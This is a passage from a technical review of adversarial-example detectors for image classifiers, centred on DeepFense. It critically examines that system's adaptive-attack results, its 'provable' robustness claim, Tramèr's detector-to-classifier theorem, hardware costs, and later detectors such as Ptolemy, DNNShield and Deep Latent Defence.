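$$\frac{19 \times 1.63 - 3 \times 1.95}{16} = 1.57.$$

Alternatively, the attack may have made larger changes than necessary against eight defenders. If so, the other lengths in the table may also be too high.

The lengths also cast doubt on whether the defenders were negatively correlated, as the designers intended. In the earlier linear model of two defenders, adding a negatively correlated second defender multiplies the required length by more than 1.41. The measured factor was $1.11/1.04 = 1.07$ at the 1% setting and $1.28/1.09 = 1.17$ at the 5% setting. In that model, these factors correspond to angles of about 41° and 63° between the defenders' most sensitive directions, so a change that helps against one also helps against the other. These angles are rough estimates, because real networks are not linear and the averages may leave out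 the hardest images.

Rouhani and colleagues compare DeepFense's results with those of published attacks on three earlier defences. MagNet stopped 1% of attacks, and Efficient Defenses and APE-GAN stopped none. Those attackers knew how the defences worked but did not have their weights. DeepFense did better even though its attacker knew more.

DeepFense has a much smaller lead in how much an attacker must change the input. The required change grew by 37% for MagNet, 30% for Efficient Defenses and 6% for APE-GAN. Rouhani and colleagues describe MagNet's increase as "only 37 percent", but their own 16 DeepFense defenders raised the required change by 38% at the 1% setting. Carlini and Wagner called the increase for the defences they broke "slight". DeepFense's clear advantage is therefore in the share of attacks stopped, which depends heavily on how well the attack suits the defence.

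### What the MNIST test leaves open

The magazine article gives no limit on the size of the change, which makes the success rates hard to interpret. Without a limit, almost every attack should be able to succeed, because an attacker who starts with a 4 could keep altering it until it became a real 9, and at the 1% setting 16 defenders accept more than 90% of real digits. A person would also see a 9, so this would not be an adversarial example in the usual sense, but it shows that an accepted image with the wrong label exists.

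The attack still failed on 66% of images at that setting. Either it had a limit the article does not mention, or the search got stuck before it found a solution. If it got stuck, a better search would succeed more often.

The article also gives the size of the change only in relative terms, so readers cannot tell how visible it would be. If the undefended attack needed a change of Euclidean length 1, spread evenly over the 784 pixels, a 57% increase would raise the change per pixel from 0.036 to 0.056, and both would be faint. With a length of 4, the change per pixel would grow from 0.14 to 0.22, which is much easier to see.

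An adaptive attacker would probably succeed more easily on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where the defenders did worse than on MNIST even against attackers who did not know about the defenders.

Testing a single attack can miss weaknesses to others. The attack minimises the Euclidean length of the change to the image, but another attacker might change a few pixels a lot or every pixel a little. *Auto-ART* (2026), a paper on automated robustness testing, cites a benchmark of 16 models against nine attacks, each at 20 strengths. Accuracy fell below random guessing when measured by the worst result across attacks.

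The complete system might do better than the latent defenders alone, because the input defender hinders attacks that rely on gradients. But Tramèr and colleagues found that attacks without gradients can work in such cases, so the input defender does not guarantee robustness.

### The claim of "provable" robustness

In the magazine article, Rouhani and colleagues write that their method withstands the strongest known attack "by provably increasing the robustness of the underlying model". They give no proof of this in the article, the CuRTAIL preprint or the DeepFense paper. The closest they come is the preprint's bound on how much a layer can amplify a change, but this applies to the main model and does not limit which images the defenders accept. Elsewhere in the article, they call it a "conjecture" that a model with enough information about its data could be made arbitrarily robust.

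They also argue that because adversarial images fail to transfer to the defenders, the defenders are guaranteed to perform well against fully informed attackers. Many attacks succeeded in their own adaptive test, which contradicts this.

A proof of robustness would have to show that, for a given image, no change within a stated distance gets a wrong label past the detector. Certified detectors provide this guarantee, but their proven accuracy is much lower than the accuracy usually reported for detectors against particular attacks. Tramèr describes one by Sheikholeslami and colleagues with a proven accuracy of 37% on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel.

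Rouhani and colleagues released their code and invited others to attack it. No other group seems to have published an adaptive test, although one could have gone unnoticed. Gan and colleagues' comparison relied on the published figures.

The lack of a published break is weak evidence that a defence is robust, because researchers may not have tried to break it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers do not usually regard breaking one defence as a contribution, so attack papers tend to cover many defences that fail in a new way.

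### Thirteen defences that failed a second test

In a 2020 study, Tramèr and colleagues selected 13 defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and defeated all of them. Almost all the original papers had included tests against adaptive attacks. The new attacks used well-known techniques and were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried. One group of designers did not respond, and all the others agreed that the attacks worked.

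Several of the 13 defences share an idea with DeepFense, which was not among them. The table gives their accuracy under the new attacks, for changes of about 8/255 per pixel.

| Idea in common with DeepFense | How the defence uses it | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---:|
| A target point for each class | Trains a classifier to place images near the point for their class | Under 0.5% |
| A statistical test for suspicious inputs | Checks how much random noise changes the classifier's scores | 0% |
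| Refusal of unusual inputs | Combines several generative models and refuses images with unusual class scores | 1% |
| Several models trained to differ | Takes a majority vote among classifiers that divide the classes differently | 5% |

The second and third defences are detectors, and their results are the most relevant to latent-space defences. Successful adversarial images against both produced class scores like those of normal images from another class. This would count against the "rarely explored regions" hypothesis, because the attacker could find images that looked statistically normal. It does not settle the question for DeepFense, where the attacker has to match the activations of up to 16 retrained networks.

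One of the other defences was applied to a CIFAR-10 model that had already been trained on adversarial examples, and it left the model less robust than that training alone would have. The defended model's reported accuracy under attack was 50.0%, but the new attack cut it to 0.16%.

Tramèr and colleagues criticise designers for testing a new defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting the attack to the new defence. The DeepFense test is open to the same criticism because it relies on a strategy that had broken MagNet. MagNet cleans images with autoencoders, while DeepFense measures distances in a chain of retrained networks, so the best attack on MagNet may work poorly against DeepFense.

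They recommend starting with the simplest attack that covers the whole defence, then finding out which components stop it. The attack should optimise a quantity that tracks success. Otherwise, even a perfect search can end with an image that the defence still rejects. A tester of DeepFense would want to know whether all 16 defenders contribute or a few raise most of the decisive alarms, but the published totals do not show this.

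Tramèr and colleagues aimed to show that the original tests were inadequate, but they accept that some versions of these techniques could still improve robustness.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr proved that a detector robust to changes of up to $\epsilon$ can be turned into a classifier robust to changes of up to $\epsilon/2$. This gives a reason to doubt very strong detection results even before anyone has attacked the detector.

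1. It runs the detector on $\hat{x}$. If the detector accepts the image, the classifier uses its label.
2. If the detector refuses, the classifier searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and uses that label.

Suppose the attacker has moved the original image $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$. The search in the second step will always find something, because $x$ itself is within range and the detector accepts it. The search might find a different image $x'$ first, but by the triangle inequality,

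$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon.$$

At that distance, a robust detector either rejects the image or labels it correctly. It accepted $x'$, so the label is correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ yields a detector that is robust at $\epsilon$, although this detector may reject more normal images. Detection is therefore easier only in that it can cover twice the distance.

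The theorem's main assumption is unlimited computing power. Searching every image within $\epsilon/2$ is not feasible for a neural network, so nobody could use the resulting classifier in practice. A good detector could therefore exist without an equally good practical classifier, as far as the theorem alone shows. Tramèr's scepticism also rests on his judgement that robust classifiers are limited by data, not computing power. He notes that training on adversarial examples can already reach 100% accuracy under attack on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the difficulty lies in new images. The two-step classifier needs no extra training data, so it would be a breakthrough even if it were extremely slow. His argument would weaken if someone found a way to gain robustness by using far more computation for each prediction.

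The proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, does not obey it, so the result does not apply to patches.

Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far better than any known at the time. One had a claimed accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 for changes with a Euclidean length of 2.9, counting refusals of altered images as successes. This implied a classifier with 75% accuracy at half that length, 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. He argues that such results arose mainly because most of the designers tested only fixed attacks.

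A claim can pass Tramèr's comparison and still be wrong. The detector that checks scores under random noise passed because its implied accuracy of 66% was below the best classifier's 79%, but Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced the detector's accuracy to 0%.

Tramèr did not include CuRTAIL or DeepFense, but his method gives a rough check on the 2017 results. It subtracts the missed attacks, the false alarms and the main model's ordinary errors from 100%. On CIFAR-10, the defenders caught 95% of fast-gradient-sign images with 21.1% false alarms. If the main model mislabels 10% of normal images, the implied accuracy is

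$$100\% - 5\% - 21.1\% - 10\% = 63.9\%.$$

That test used changes of 0.05 to 0.5 per pixel. If the result held against every attack up to 0.1, it would imply that a classifier could reach 63.9% accuracy at 0.05. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 44%. The comparison is approximate because the published detection rate combines all the attack strengths, but it suggests that the CIFAR-10 figures measure how well the defenders catch a particular attack and would not hold against a strong adaptive one.

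For MNIST, the same calculation with an assumed error of 2% gives 88.8%, below the 94% that the best classifier achieved at half the largest change. The claim is plausible by this standard, but a single latent defender stopped fewer than half of the attacks in the adaptive test.

Certified defences offer some support for the factor of two. The best certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison had a proven accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, close to the certified detector's 37% at 8/255.

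### Robust classifiers and automated attacks since 2025

Researchers now have a common test for robust classifiers in AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, a public leaderboard. *Auto-ART* reports that when AutoAttack's creators retested more than 50 defended models, the claimed accuracy under attack was over ten percentage points too high for most of them.

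Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the models on RobustBench with ordinary classifiers.

| Dataset and largest change per pixel | Robust models | Average accuracy, normal images | Average accuracy under attack | Best ordinary model, normal images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 91.0% |

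The most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of normal images correctly and 75.28% under attack. By Tramèr's theorem, a detector that did better than 75.28% against all changes of up to 16/255 would imply that a more robust classifier exists. Designers can compare their own claims with this figure.

AutoAttack is designed for classifiers that label every image. Tramèr noted that detectors had no comparable benchmark, and a designer still has to adapt the attack to each detector. By March 2025, AI agents could do some of this work, although Tramèr and colleagues had argued in 2020 that nobody could automate it.

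Carlini and colleagues gave language-model agents the description and code of each defence and asked them to produce images that would defeat it. Their benchmark has 51 implementations from real research projects and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. The best agent on the real defences defeated 21% of them. Another, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, defeated 75% of the simplified defences but only 13% of the real ones. Giving the agents the paper describing a successful attack on a defence did not significantly improve their results. Language models have become much better at programming since then, so current agents could probably defeat many more of the defences.

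An agent's success in this benchmark does not prove that a defence is broken, because Carlini and colleagues may have run some defences with poor settings. They found 211 suitable papers with public code but could reproduce the defences from only 46. The other attempts usually failed because of outdated software libraries or missing instructions. CuRTAIL's code was written for the 2017 version of the TensorFlow library, so anyone testing it now might face the same problem.

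## Computing time, memory and energy

Each latent defender adds about as much computation as one more run of the main model. Almost all of this comes from the copied network, and about 0.2% comes from the projection onto principal components. A system with 16 defenders, the largest in the adaptive tests on MNIST, therefore needs about 17 times as much computation as the main model alone.

### Counting the multiplications

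The DeepFense model for MNIST has two convolutional layers, with 20 and 50 filters of 5 by 5, each followed by pooling that halves the width and height. Two dense layers follow, with 500 and 10 outputs. The number of multiplications in a layer is its number of outputs times the number of weights used to compute each output. Without padding (a border of zeros that some networks add), a 5 by 5 filter fits into a 28 by 28 image in 24 by 24 positions.

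| Layer | Outputs | Multiplications per output | Multiplications | Weights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First convolution | 11,520 | 25 | 288,000 | 500 |
| Second convolution | 3,200 | 500 | 1,600,000 | 25,000 |
| First dense layer | 500 | 800 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Output layer | 10 | 500 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Whole network | | | 2,293,000 | 430,500 |
| Projection from 500 to 10 | 10 | 500 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

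A defender at the second-to-last layer needs only the 500 activations, so it can skip the copy's output layer after training. The projection is the same size as that layer, so the total is again 2,293,000. Scaling the vector to length 1 takes about 1,000 more operations, and computing the distance takes 10 multiplications. In the CuRTAIL preprint, Rouhani and colleagues likewise say that a latent defender takes as much computation as one forward pass through the main model.

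The projection adds computation on MNIST, although they justify it partly on the grounds that long vectors require more computation. The defender measures the distance to only one class centre, which takes 500 multiplications in the original space and 5,010 with the projection included. The projection would save computation if the defender used a full covariance matrix for each class, since multiplying a vector by a 500 by 500 matrix takes 250,000 multiplications. With plain distance, whether to project depends on how well distances separate normal and adversarial inputs.

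The copies need far more computation for colour photographs. If padding keeps the image size constant through the 3 by 3 convolutions, the DeepFense model for CIFAR-10 needs about 409 million multiplications per image, 178 times as many as the MNIST model. Sixteen defenders would add about 6.5 billion multiplications per image.

Memory use also grows with each copy. Sixteen MNIST defenders store about 6.9 million weights, including 80,000 for the projections. Most of the rest are in the first dense layer, although most of the computation happens in the second convolution.

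### What running in parallel saves

The copies do not depend on one another's results, and only the defenders' last step requires the main model's answer. With enough hardware, the main model and all 16 defenders can therefore run at the same time and finish in little more than the time of one run.

Running the networks in parallel reduces delay, but the system still performs the same multiplications, uses roughly the same energy for them and needs more hardware. On a single processor that is already fully occupied, 16 defenders would make each image take about 17 times as long. Rouhani and colleagues ran the networks one after another on a desktop graphics processor (GPU). They describe the minimum overhead, with one latent and one input defender, as a doubling of the running time.

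The later defenders in a chain can add a lot of computation for little extra protection. On MNIST at the 1% setting, going from 4 to 16 defenders stopped only two percentage points more of the adaptive attacks but raised the total number of multiplications per image from 11.5 million to 39.0 million.

Designers have to train the chain in order, but this is a one-time cost that the operator does not pay again for each image.

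### The cost of rebuilding the image

The input defender rebuilds the image from a dictionary of patches, and Rouhani and colleagues estimate its computing time for each patch as

$$\beta n(kl + k^2),$$

where $n$ is the number of values in the patch, $l$ is the number of dictionary columns, $k$ is the number of columns used in the reconstruction, and $\beta$ is the number of clock cycles per arithmetic operation. The $kl$ term covers the search, which compares the patch with all $l$ columns in each of $k$ rounds. The $k^2$ term covers refitting the columns chosen so far.

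An MNIST patch has 49 values. With 225 dictionary columns and five rounds, it needs

$$49 \times (5 \times 225 + 5^2) = 56{,}350$$

operations. The image contains 16 such patches, so the total is about 900,000, or 39% of the multiplications in a run of the main model. The search accounts for 98% of this. On CIFAR-10 the same settings give about 3.5 million operations, less than 1% of the much larger main model's work.

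The input defender is harder to run alongside the main model than a latent defender is, because it uses the dictionary of the predicted class and so cannot start until the main model has finished. It could start earlier by rebuilding the image with all ten dictionaries, but that would take ten times the computation. The rounds within a patch must also run in order, although different patches can run in parallel.

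### Fitting the defenders onto a chip

DeepFense runs the defenders on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure for a particular task. The defenders mainly use the chip's multiply-accumulate units, which multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. This is the basic step in convolutional and dense layers, including the projection.

The design uses several processing units in parallel, each computing a different output. Within each unit, several processing engines handle different inputs to that output at the same time. With four units of eight engines each, the dense layer with 800 inputs and 500 outputs would need about 12,500 steps instead of 400,000.

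Adding processing units does not always speed up a layer. A layer with ten outputs takes two rounds on either five or eight units, and with eight, six are idle in the second round. Rouhani's dissertation therefore describes two ways to use the units. They can divide the outputs for one image among themselves, which reduces the delay for that image, or each can process a different image, which suits a steady stream. The software chooses between these options based on the network and the available hardware.

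Memory is the other constraint. The weights stay in a large main memory, and the chip moves them into small, fast blocks of memory when it needs them. Rouhani and colleagues found that this fast memory and the multiply-accumulate units were the main bottlenecks. Their software looks for the number of defenders $N_{def}$ and processing units per defender $N_{PU}$ that give the greatest robustness within three limits:

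$$T_{def}^{max} \le T_u,$$

$$N_{def} \times N_{PU} \times DSP_{PU} \le R_u,$$

$$N_{PU} \times \Big[\max_i \text{size}(W^i) + \max_i\big(|X^i| + |X^{i+1}|\big)\Big] \le M_u .$$

The first constraint keeps the longest delay within the user's limit $T_u$. The second keeps the total number of multiply-accumulate units, with $DSP_{PU}$ in each processing unit, within the available number $R_u$. The third reserves enough fast memory, within the limit $M_u$, for the largest layer's weights and the largest pair of successive activation lists. On MNIST, each processing unit needs enough memory for about 412,000 numbers.

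If a chip has 200 multiply-accumulate units and each processing unit uses ten, it has room for 20 processing units. That is enough for four defenders with five each or ten defenders with two each. Ten defenders would provide more checks, but each would take about 2.5 times as long, so a strict time limit could rule them out. The software first subtracts the input defender's fixed time and memory from the budget, then tries every value of $N_{PU}$ and calculates how many defenders fit.

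The optimisation's memory limit does not account for the number of defenders, which makes sense if they take turns using the same memory but not if they all run at once. The optimisation also sets no limit on false alarms, so a user with a large chip could end up with a system that rejects too many normal images.

The input defender has its own circuit, which mostly multiplies pairs of numbers and sums the products. Adding 64 products one at a time takes 63 steps, but adding them in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on, takes six. Rouhani explains that the circuit also saves memory by storing intermediate results in the space that held a chosen dictionary column, since the search never picks the same column twice.

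### Measured speed and energy use

Rouhani and colleagues tested the design on two FPGAs, a small Zynq and a larger, more expensive UltraScale, both running at 150 MHz. They compared these with two low-power Nvidia computer boards, the Jetson TK1 and the newer TX2, which ran the defence in optimised software. Every test used one latent and one input defender. The table shows how many times more images per second each FPGA processed per watt than the Nvidia boards.

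| FPGA | TK1, processor only | TX2, processor only | TK1 with GPU | TX2 with GPU |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Zynq | 38 | 6.2 | 9 | 2.74 |
| UltraScale | 193 | 31.7 | 45.7 | 41.5 |

The paper's claimed improvement of up to two orders of magnitude matches the comparison with the TK1's processor, the least efficient option in the table. The Zynq's advantage over the TX2 with its GPU is less than threefold. The FPGA power figures are estimates from the chip-design software, so a finished device may draw a different amount.

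In the GPU columns, the Zynq row implies that the TX2 is 3.3 times as efficient as the TK1, but the UltraScale row implies that it is only 1.1 times as efficient. In the processor-only columns, both rows imply a ratio of about 6.1.

Averaging could explain this discrepancy, because each figure is an average, presumably over the three datasets, and averages of ratios need not agree with one another. But it could explain the whole discrepancy only if the UltraScale were at least 15 times as efficient as the Zynq on one of the datasets ($41.5/2.74 = 15.1$), and the other three columns imply a factor of about 5. One figure could also be wrong, because a value of about 14 in place of 41.5 would agree with all the others.

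These ratios compare ways of running the defence. They do not measure how much energy the defence adds to an unprotected model, which an operator would need to know when deciding whether to install it.

On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the UltraScale can run eight defenders at 1,400 images a second, while the TX2's processor can run only one. Using eight defenders instead of one raises the AUC from 0.76 to 0.96 against attackers who do not know about the defenders. By the same count as for MNIST, the SVHN network needs about 5.4 million multiplications per image, so eight copies at this speed perform about 61 billion a second. The comparison with the TX2 leaves out its GPU, which might have run more than one defender.

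### Later detectors with hardware support

Later groups have tried to avoid running a complete second network. Ptolemy, the detector that traces the neurons contributing most to an answer, needs no copy of the main model. To run it, Gan and colleagues designed additions to a neural-network chip that increase the chip's area by 5.2%, and they estimated speed and energy use by simulation.

Ptolemy's overhead depends heavily on the version and the main model. The fastest version adds only 2.1% to the running time of the eight-layer AlexNet, because it traces neurons in one layer while the chip computes the next. It uses 16% more energy, because the tracing still takes energy when it runs in parallel. On the 18-layer ResNet18, the same version takes 2.1 times as long as the main model alone. The most accurate version takes 12.3 times as long on AlexNet and 195.4 times as long on ResNet18.

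When Gan and colleagues traced only the last three layers of AlexNet, the running time of their most accurate version fell from 12.3 to 1.1 times that of the main model, and it detected attacks almost as well.

Gan and colleagues also rebuilt DeepFense on the same simulated hardware with 1, 8 and 16 defenders. On ResNet18, the fastest version of Ptolemy had 89% less time overhead and 59% less energy overhead than DeepFense with a single defender. If Ptolemy adds 1.1 times the main model's running time, the 89% figure implies that one DeepFense defender adds about ten times that running time, which is surprising because a copy of the main model should add about one. The rebuilt version may have included the input defender, whose step-by-step search is poorly suited to this hardware, but Gan and colleagues do not explain the difference. Their results favour Ptolemy, though the size of its advantage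 is unclear.

*DNNShield* (Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) runs the main model again with some of its smaller weights randomly removed, and flags the image if the class probabilities change too much. It removes more weights when the first prediction is more confident, because adversarial images classified with high confidence take more disturbance to change the prediction. More than 80% of normal images need only one extra run.

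On the 1,000-class ImageNet task, DNNShield detected 86% of attacks on the VGG16 network and 88% on ResNet50, with a false-alarm rate of 6% on both. On an FPGA, the running time was 2 times that of the main model for VGG16 and 1.53 times for ResNet50. On a GPU, it was 15 to 25 times that of the main model, mainly because generating the random numbers was slow. The FPGA drew about 4% more power and ran for longer, so the energy per image rose by roughly 110% for VGG16 and 60% for ResNet50.

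| Detector | Main model and images | Detection | Running time (main model alone = 1) |
|---|---|---|---:|
| CuRTAIL, one latent and one input defender | Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 95% of Carlini-Wagner images at 17.9% false alarms | About 2 |
| Ptolemy, most accurate version, last three layers | AlexNet, ImageNet | AUC of about 0.94 | 1.1 |
| DNNShield | ResNet50, ImageNet | 88% at 6% false alarms | 1.53 |
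| DNNShield | VGG16, ImageNet | 86% at 6% false alarms | 2 |

The detection figures are for different attacks and networks, so the table does not show which detector is best. It does suggest that detectors can work on the full ImageNet task without needing more computing resources than a single DeepFense defender.

All the detection rates in the table come from attacks that did not target the detector. Samavatian and colleagues also tested attacks that made an adversarial image's class probabilities resemble those of a normal image. At the second-strongest setting, DNNShield detected 95% of these attacks on VGG16 and 84% on ResNet50. At the strongest setting, these rates fell to 81% and 39%, but the changes to the images were clearly visible, and many of the attacks failed even against the unprotected model.

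Another approach is to build a chip that runs any main model and detection network together. *DNNGuard*, by Wang, Hou and colleagues, puts a neural-network accelerator and an ordinary processor core on one chip. The core handles operations that the accelerator does not support, which could help with a step such as DeepFense's patch search. In tests with six main models and three detection networks, the chip was on average 1.42 times as fast as earlier accelerators. If an earlier chip took twice as long with a detector as without one, this speedup would reduce that to about 1.4 times as long. The chip does not make the detection networks better at finding attacks. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proposed a successor, sDNNGuard, that also runs the main model and the defence simultaneously.

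In *GERALT*, Chen and Ray reduce computation by having a small detection network process the image first and pass its intermediate results to the classifier, which can then skip its own early layers. They used this to speed up feature squeezing, a method that compares a model's predictions on simplified versions of an image. On photographs of traffic signs, the combined system ran about three times as fast and detected 94.8% of adversarial images. The classifier's accuracy rose from 93.6% to 94.7% when they adjusted the detection network to produce results of the right size, but fell to 76.6% at best when they merely resized the results. They tested only the DeepFool attack and give no false-alarm rate.

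DeepFense could share computation in a similar way if its designers froze the copy's early layers and retrained only the later ones. On MNIST, a defender that reused the main model's two convolutional layers would need 405,000 multiplications of its own, 18% of the present number. But an attack that disrupted the shared layers would affect both networks, so the defender would be less independent of the main model.

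## Detectors that read the main model's own activations

A detector can read the activations that the main model already produces for each image, instead of running a copied network. It then needs only a small extra module to turn the activations into a score. However, it can no longer raise an alarm when the main model and a retrained copy disagree. In any successful attack, the main model's last layers lead to the wrong class, so a detector that reads them can only look for signs that the activations are unusual.

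### A cascade of classifiers on convolutional layers

In *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, Li and Li began with the low-variance principal components of a dense layer, where some adversarial images lay five or ten standard deviations from the average. A classifier on those components separated adversarial from normal images with 99% accuracy. They abandoned it because the components contribute almost nothing to the main model's output, so an attacker who knew about the detector could remove the abnormal values without weakening the attack.

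Their final detector reads convolutional layers instead. Such a layer outputs one small image per filter, so with $K$ filters, each position in the picture has a vector of $K$ numbers. Li and Li treat the vectors from one image as a sample from a distribution and summarise it. For each filter, they record the smallest and largest values and the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They also apply PCA, using components learned from normal images, and record the average size of each coordinate:

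$$x_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{|z_{jk}|}{s_k}.$$

Here $z_{jk}$ is the coordinate of position $j$ along component $k$, $s_k$ is that component's standard deviation in normal images, and $n$ is the number of positions. A layer with 64 filters yields 384 numbers.

A linear support vector machine, which separates two groups with a flat boundary, then classifies these numbers. Each layer has its own classifier, and together they form a cascade. If the first layer's classifier labels an image normal with high confidence, the system accepts the image. Otherwise the image goes on to the next layer, whose classifier also uses the earlier statistics. The system flags an image only if no stage accepts it, so the fractions passed on at each stage multiply. If each of five stages passes on 97% of the adversarial images and 40% of the normal ones that reach it, the cascade detects $0.97^5 \approx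 86\%$ of attacks with a false-alarm rate of $0.4^5 \approx 1\%$.

Li and Li trained the cascade on 45,000 normal ImageNet photographs and 2,000 adversarial ones made with the original attack by Szegedy and colleagues. It classified 83.4% of test images correctly on AlexNet (AUC 0.907) and 90.7% on VGG-16. They argued that the statistics would block gradient-based attacks, but did not test an adaptive attack.

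Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the detector for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and trained it on images from their own attack, which they did not adapt to evade the detector. The first stage caught 62% of adversarial MNIST images with a false-alarm rate of 37%, and 56% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images with a false-alarm rate of 40%. If the scores for clean and adversarial images follow bell curves of equal width, these results correspond to AUCs of about 0.67 and 0.61.

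They contrast this with the original first stage, which they say detected 80% of attacks without false alarms. But Li and Li reported that the first stage could clear 80% of normal images without also clearing an adversarial one, so the two results measure different things.

Carlini and Wagner also describe the cascade as rejecting an image if any stage does, the reverse of the original rule. False alarms then accumulate, and they report overall rates of 92% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10. Five independent stages that each reject 37% of normal images would together reject 90%. Under the original rule, which rejects an image only if every stage does, the same five stages would cause almost no false alarms but catch only $0.62^5 = 9\%$ of attacks, so stages this weak are of little use under either rule. The retest does not cover ImageNet, where the original results came from, although Carlini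 and Wagner cite earlier findings that ImageNet classifiers are even easier to attack.

### Small networks attached to inner layers

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues used a small neural network instead of hand-picked statistics in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017). They attached it to an inner layer of a ResNet, a network in which each block adds its output to its input, and trained it to distinguish the activations of normal images from those of adversarial ones. The detector learns which patterns matter, but it needs adversarial examples for training.

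They considered both attackers who know only the main model and attackers who can also access the detector, and concluded that reliable detection is possible. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) notes that the best place to attach the detector varied with the attack, and that the detector's precision depended on the attack's settings. An operator might therefore need several detectors to cover different attacks.

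Carlini and Wagner attached the detector to the first block of a CIFAR-10 network. It caught 99% of images from the fast gradient sign method and JSMA. The best version they could train caught 81% of images from their own attack, with a false-alarm rate of 28%, and small changes to the training procedure greatly affected the results.

For the adaptive test, they joined the two networks into one. Let $Z_i(x)$ be the main model's score for class $i$ before the softmax, and let $D(x)$ be the detector's score, which is positive for a suspicious image. The joint network has one extra class for "adversarial":

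$$G_i(x) = Z_i(x) \text{ for } i \le N, \qquad G_{N+1}(x) = \big(D(x) + 1\big)\max_j Z_j(x).$$

Suppose the wrong class has the highest score, 8, among the original classes. If $D$ is 0.5, the extra class scores 12, which is higher, so the attack fails. If $D$ is −0.5, the extra class scores 4, and the image gets the wrong label without being detected. An attacker can therefore run an ordinary attack on $G$ with the wrong class as the target. The formula also keeps all the scores on a similar scale, which makes the optimisation easier.

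This attack completely defeated the detector. The average Euclidean length of the change rose 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, but people still could not see it. The attacker did not need the detector's weights. When Carlini and Wagner trained two detectors on separate halves of the data, 84% of the images that fooled one also fooled the other. A higher confidence setting raised this to 98%.

They also tested a detector by Feinman and colleagues that resembles a latent defender without the retraining. It compares the image's activations in the last hidden layer with those of all training images in the predicted class $t$:

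$$\text{density}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s \in X_t}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|a(x) - a(s)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $X_t$ is the set of training images, $a$ gives an image's activations, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the similarity falls with distance. The detector flags images with low density. It detected Carlini-Wagner images on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, where for 80% of test images the closest adversarial example had a higher density than the original.

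That result is direct evidence against the "rarely explored regions" hypothesis, at least for a network that hasn't been retrained to form tight clusters. The method did better on MNIST, even against an adaptive attack. Every attack still succeeded, but the average change grew from 2.05 to 3.81, large enough for people to begin to notice.

### Encoders and nearest neighbours around a robust model

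*Deep Latent Defence* (Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues, 2019) combines a detector with a main model trained on adversarial examples. The defence attaches a small network, called an encoder, to each of the first three layers of an MNIST model and the first two of an SVHN model. The encoders compress the activations to 10 numbers for MNIST and 100 for SVHN.

To train an encoder, they pair it with a decoder that feeds the rebuilt activations back into the main model. The main model's weights stay fixed, and the encoder and decoder learn to preserve whatever it needs for correct classification. A second loss arranges the classes. For two images whose encodings are a distance $D$ apart, it is

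$$J = (1 - Y)\,\tfrac{1}{2}D^2 + Y\,\tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,\, 1 - D)^2,$$

where $Y$ is 0 if the images belong to the same class and 1 if they do not. The loss pulls images of the same class together and pushes images of different classes apart until they are a distance of 1 from each other. Beyond that point, there is nothing to gain from further separation, so this loss avoids the unlimited outward push in DeepFense's version.

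After training, Zizzo and colleagues discard the decoder and encode the training images. For a new image, the detector finds the ten closest training images in each encoder's space. The score is the total number of these neighbours whose class differs from the main model's prediction. For example, if the main model labels a 4 as a 9, and 8, 6 and 3 of the neighbours in the three spaces are not 9s, the score is 17 out of 30. The detector flags the image if the score exceeds a threshold, which Zizzo and colleagues set using 750 images held out from the test set.

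Searching for neighbours uses up much of the computation saved by not running a copy of the model. Comparing one image with 60,000 MNIST training images in three ten-dimensional spaces takes 1.8 million multiplications, while one run of the DeepFense model for MNIST takes 2.3 million. A faster search method could reduce the number of multiplications in the search.

The table shows how much the detector adds to the robust main model. Projected gradient descent is an iterative gradient attack that starts from a randomly altered image. The last column gives the share of misclassified images that the detector flags, calculated from the other two columns.

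| Dataset and attack | Classified correctly | Classified correctly or flagged | Misclassified images flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, projected gradient descent | 91.2% | 97.6% | 72% |
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | 11.7% | 96.1% | 96% |
| MNIST, adaptive | 92.7% | 95.6% | 40% |
| SVHN, projected gradient descent | 22.6% | 79.7% | 74% |
| SVHN, Carlini-Wagner | 3.2% | 99.4% | 99% |
| SVHN, adaptive | 28.9% | 51.3% | 32% |

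The false-alarm rate was 1.96% on MNIST and 10.02% on SVHN. Half of the false alarms on MNIST and about 40% on SVHN were for normal images that the main model had misclassified, so those alarms prevented ordinary mistakes.

Counting neighbours gives an attacker no gradient to follow, so Zizzo and colleagues designed an adaptive attack that pulls the image's encodings towards the average encoding of the wrong class. They tuned the strength of this pull to do the most damage. On MNIST, most of the good result under this attack comes from the robust main model, which already classifies 92.7% of the altered images correctly.

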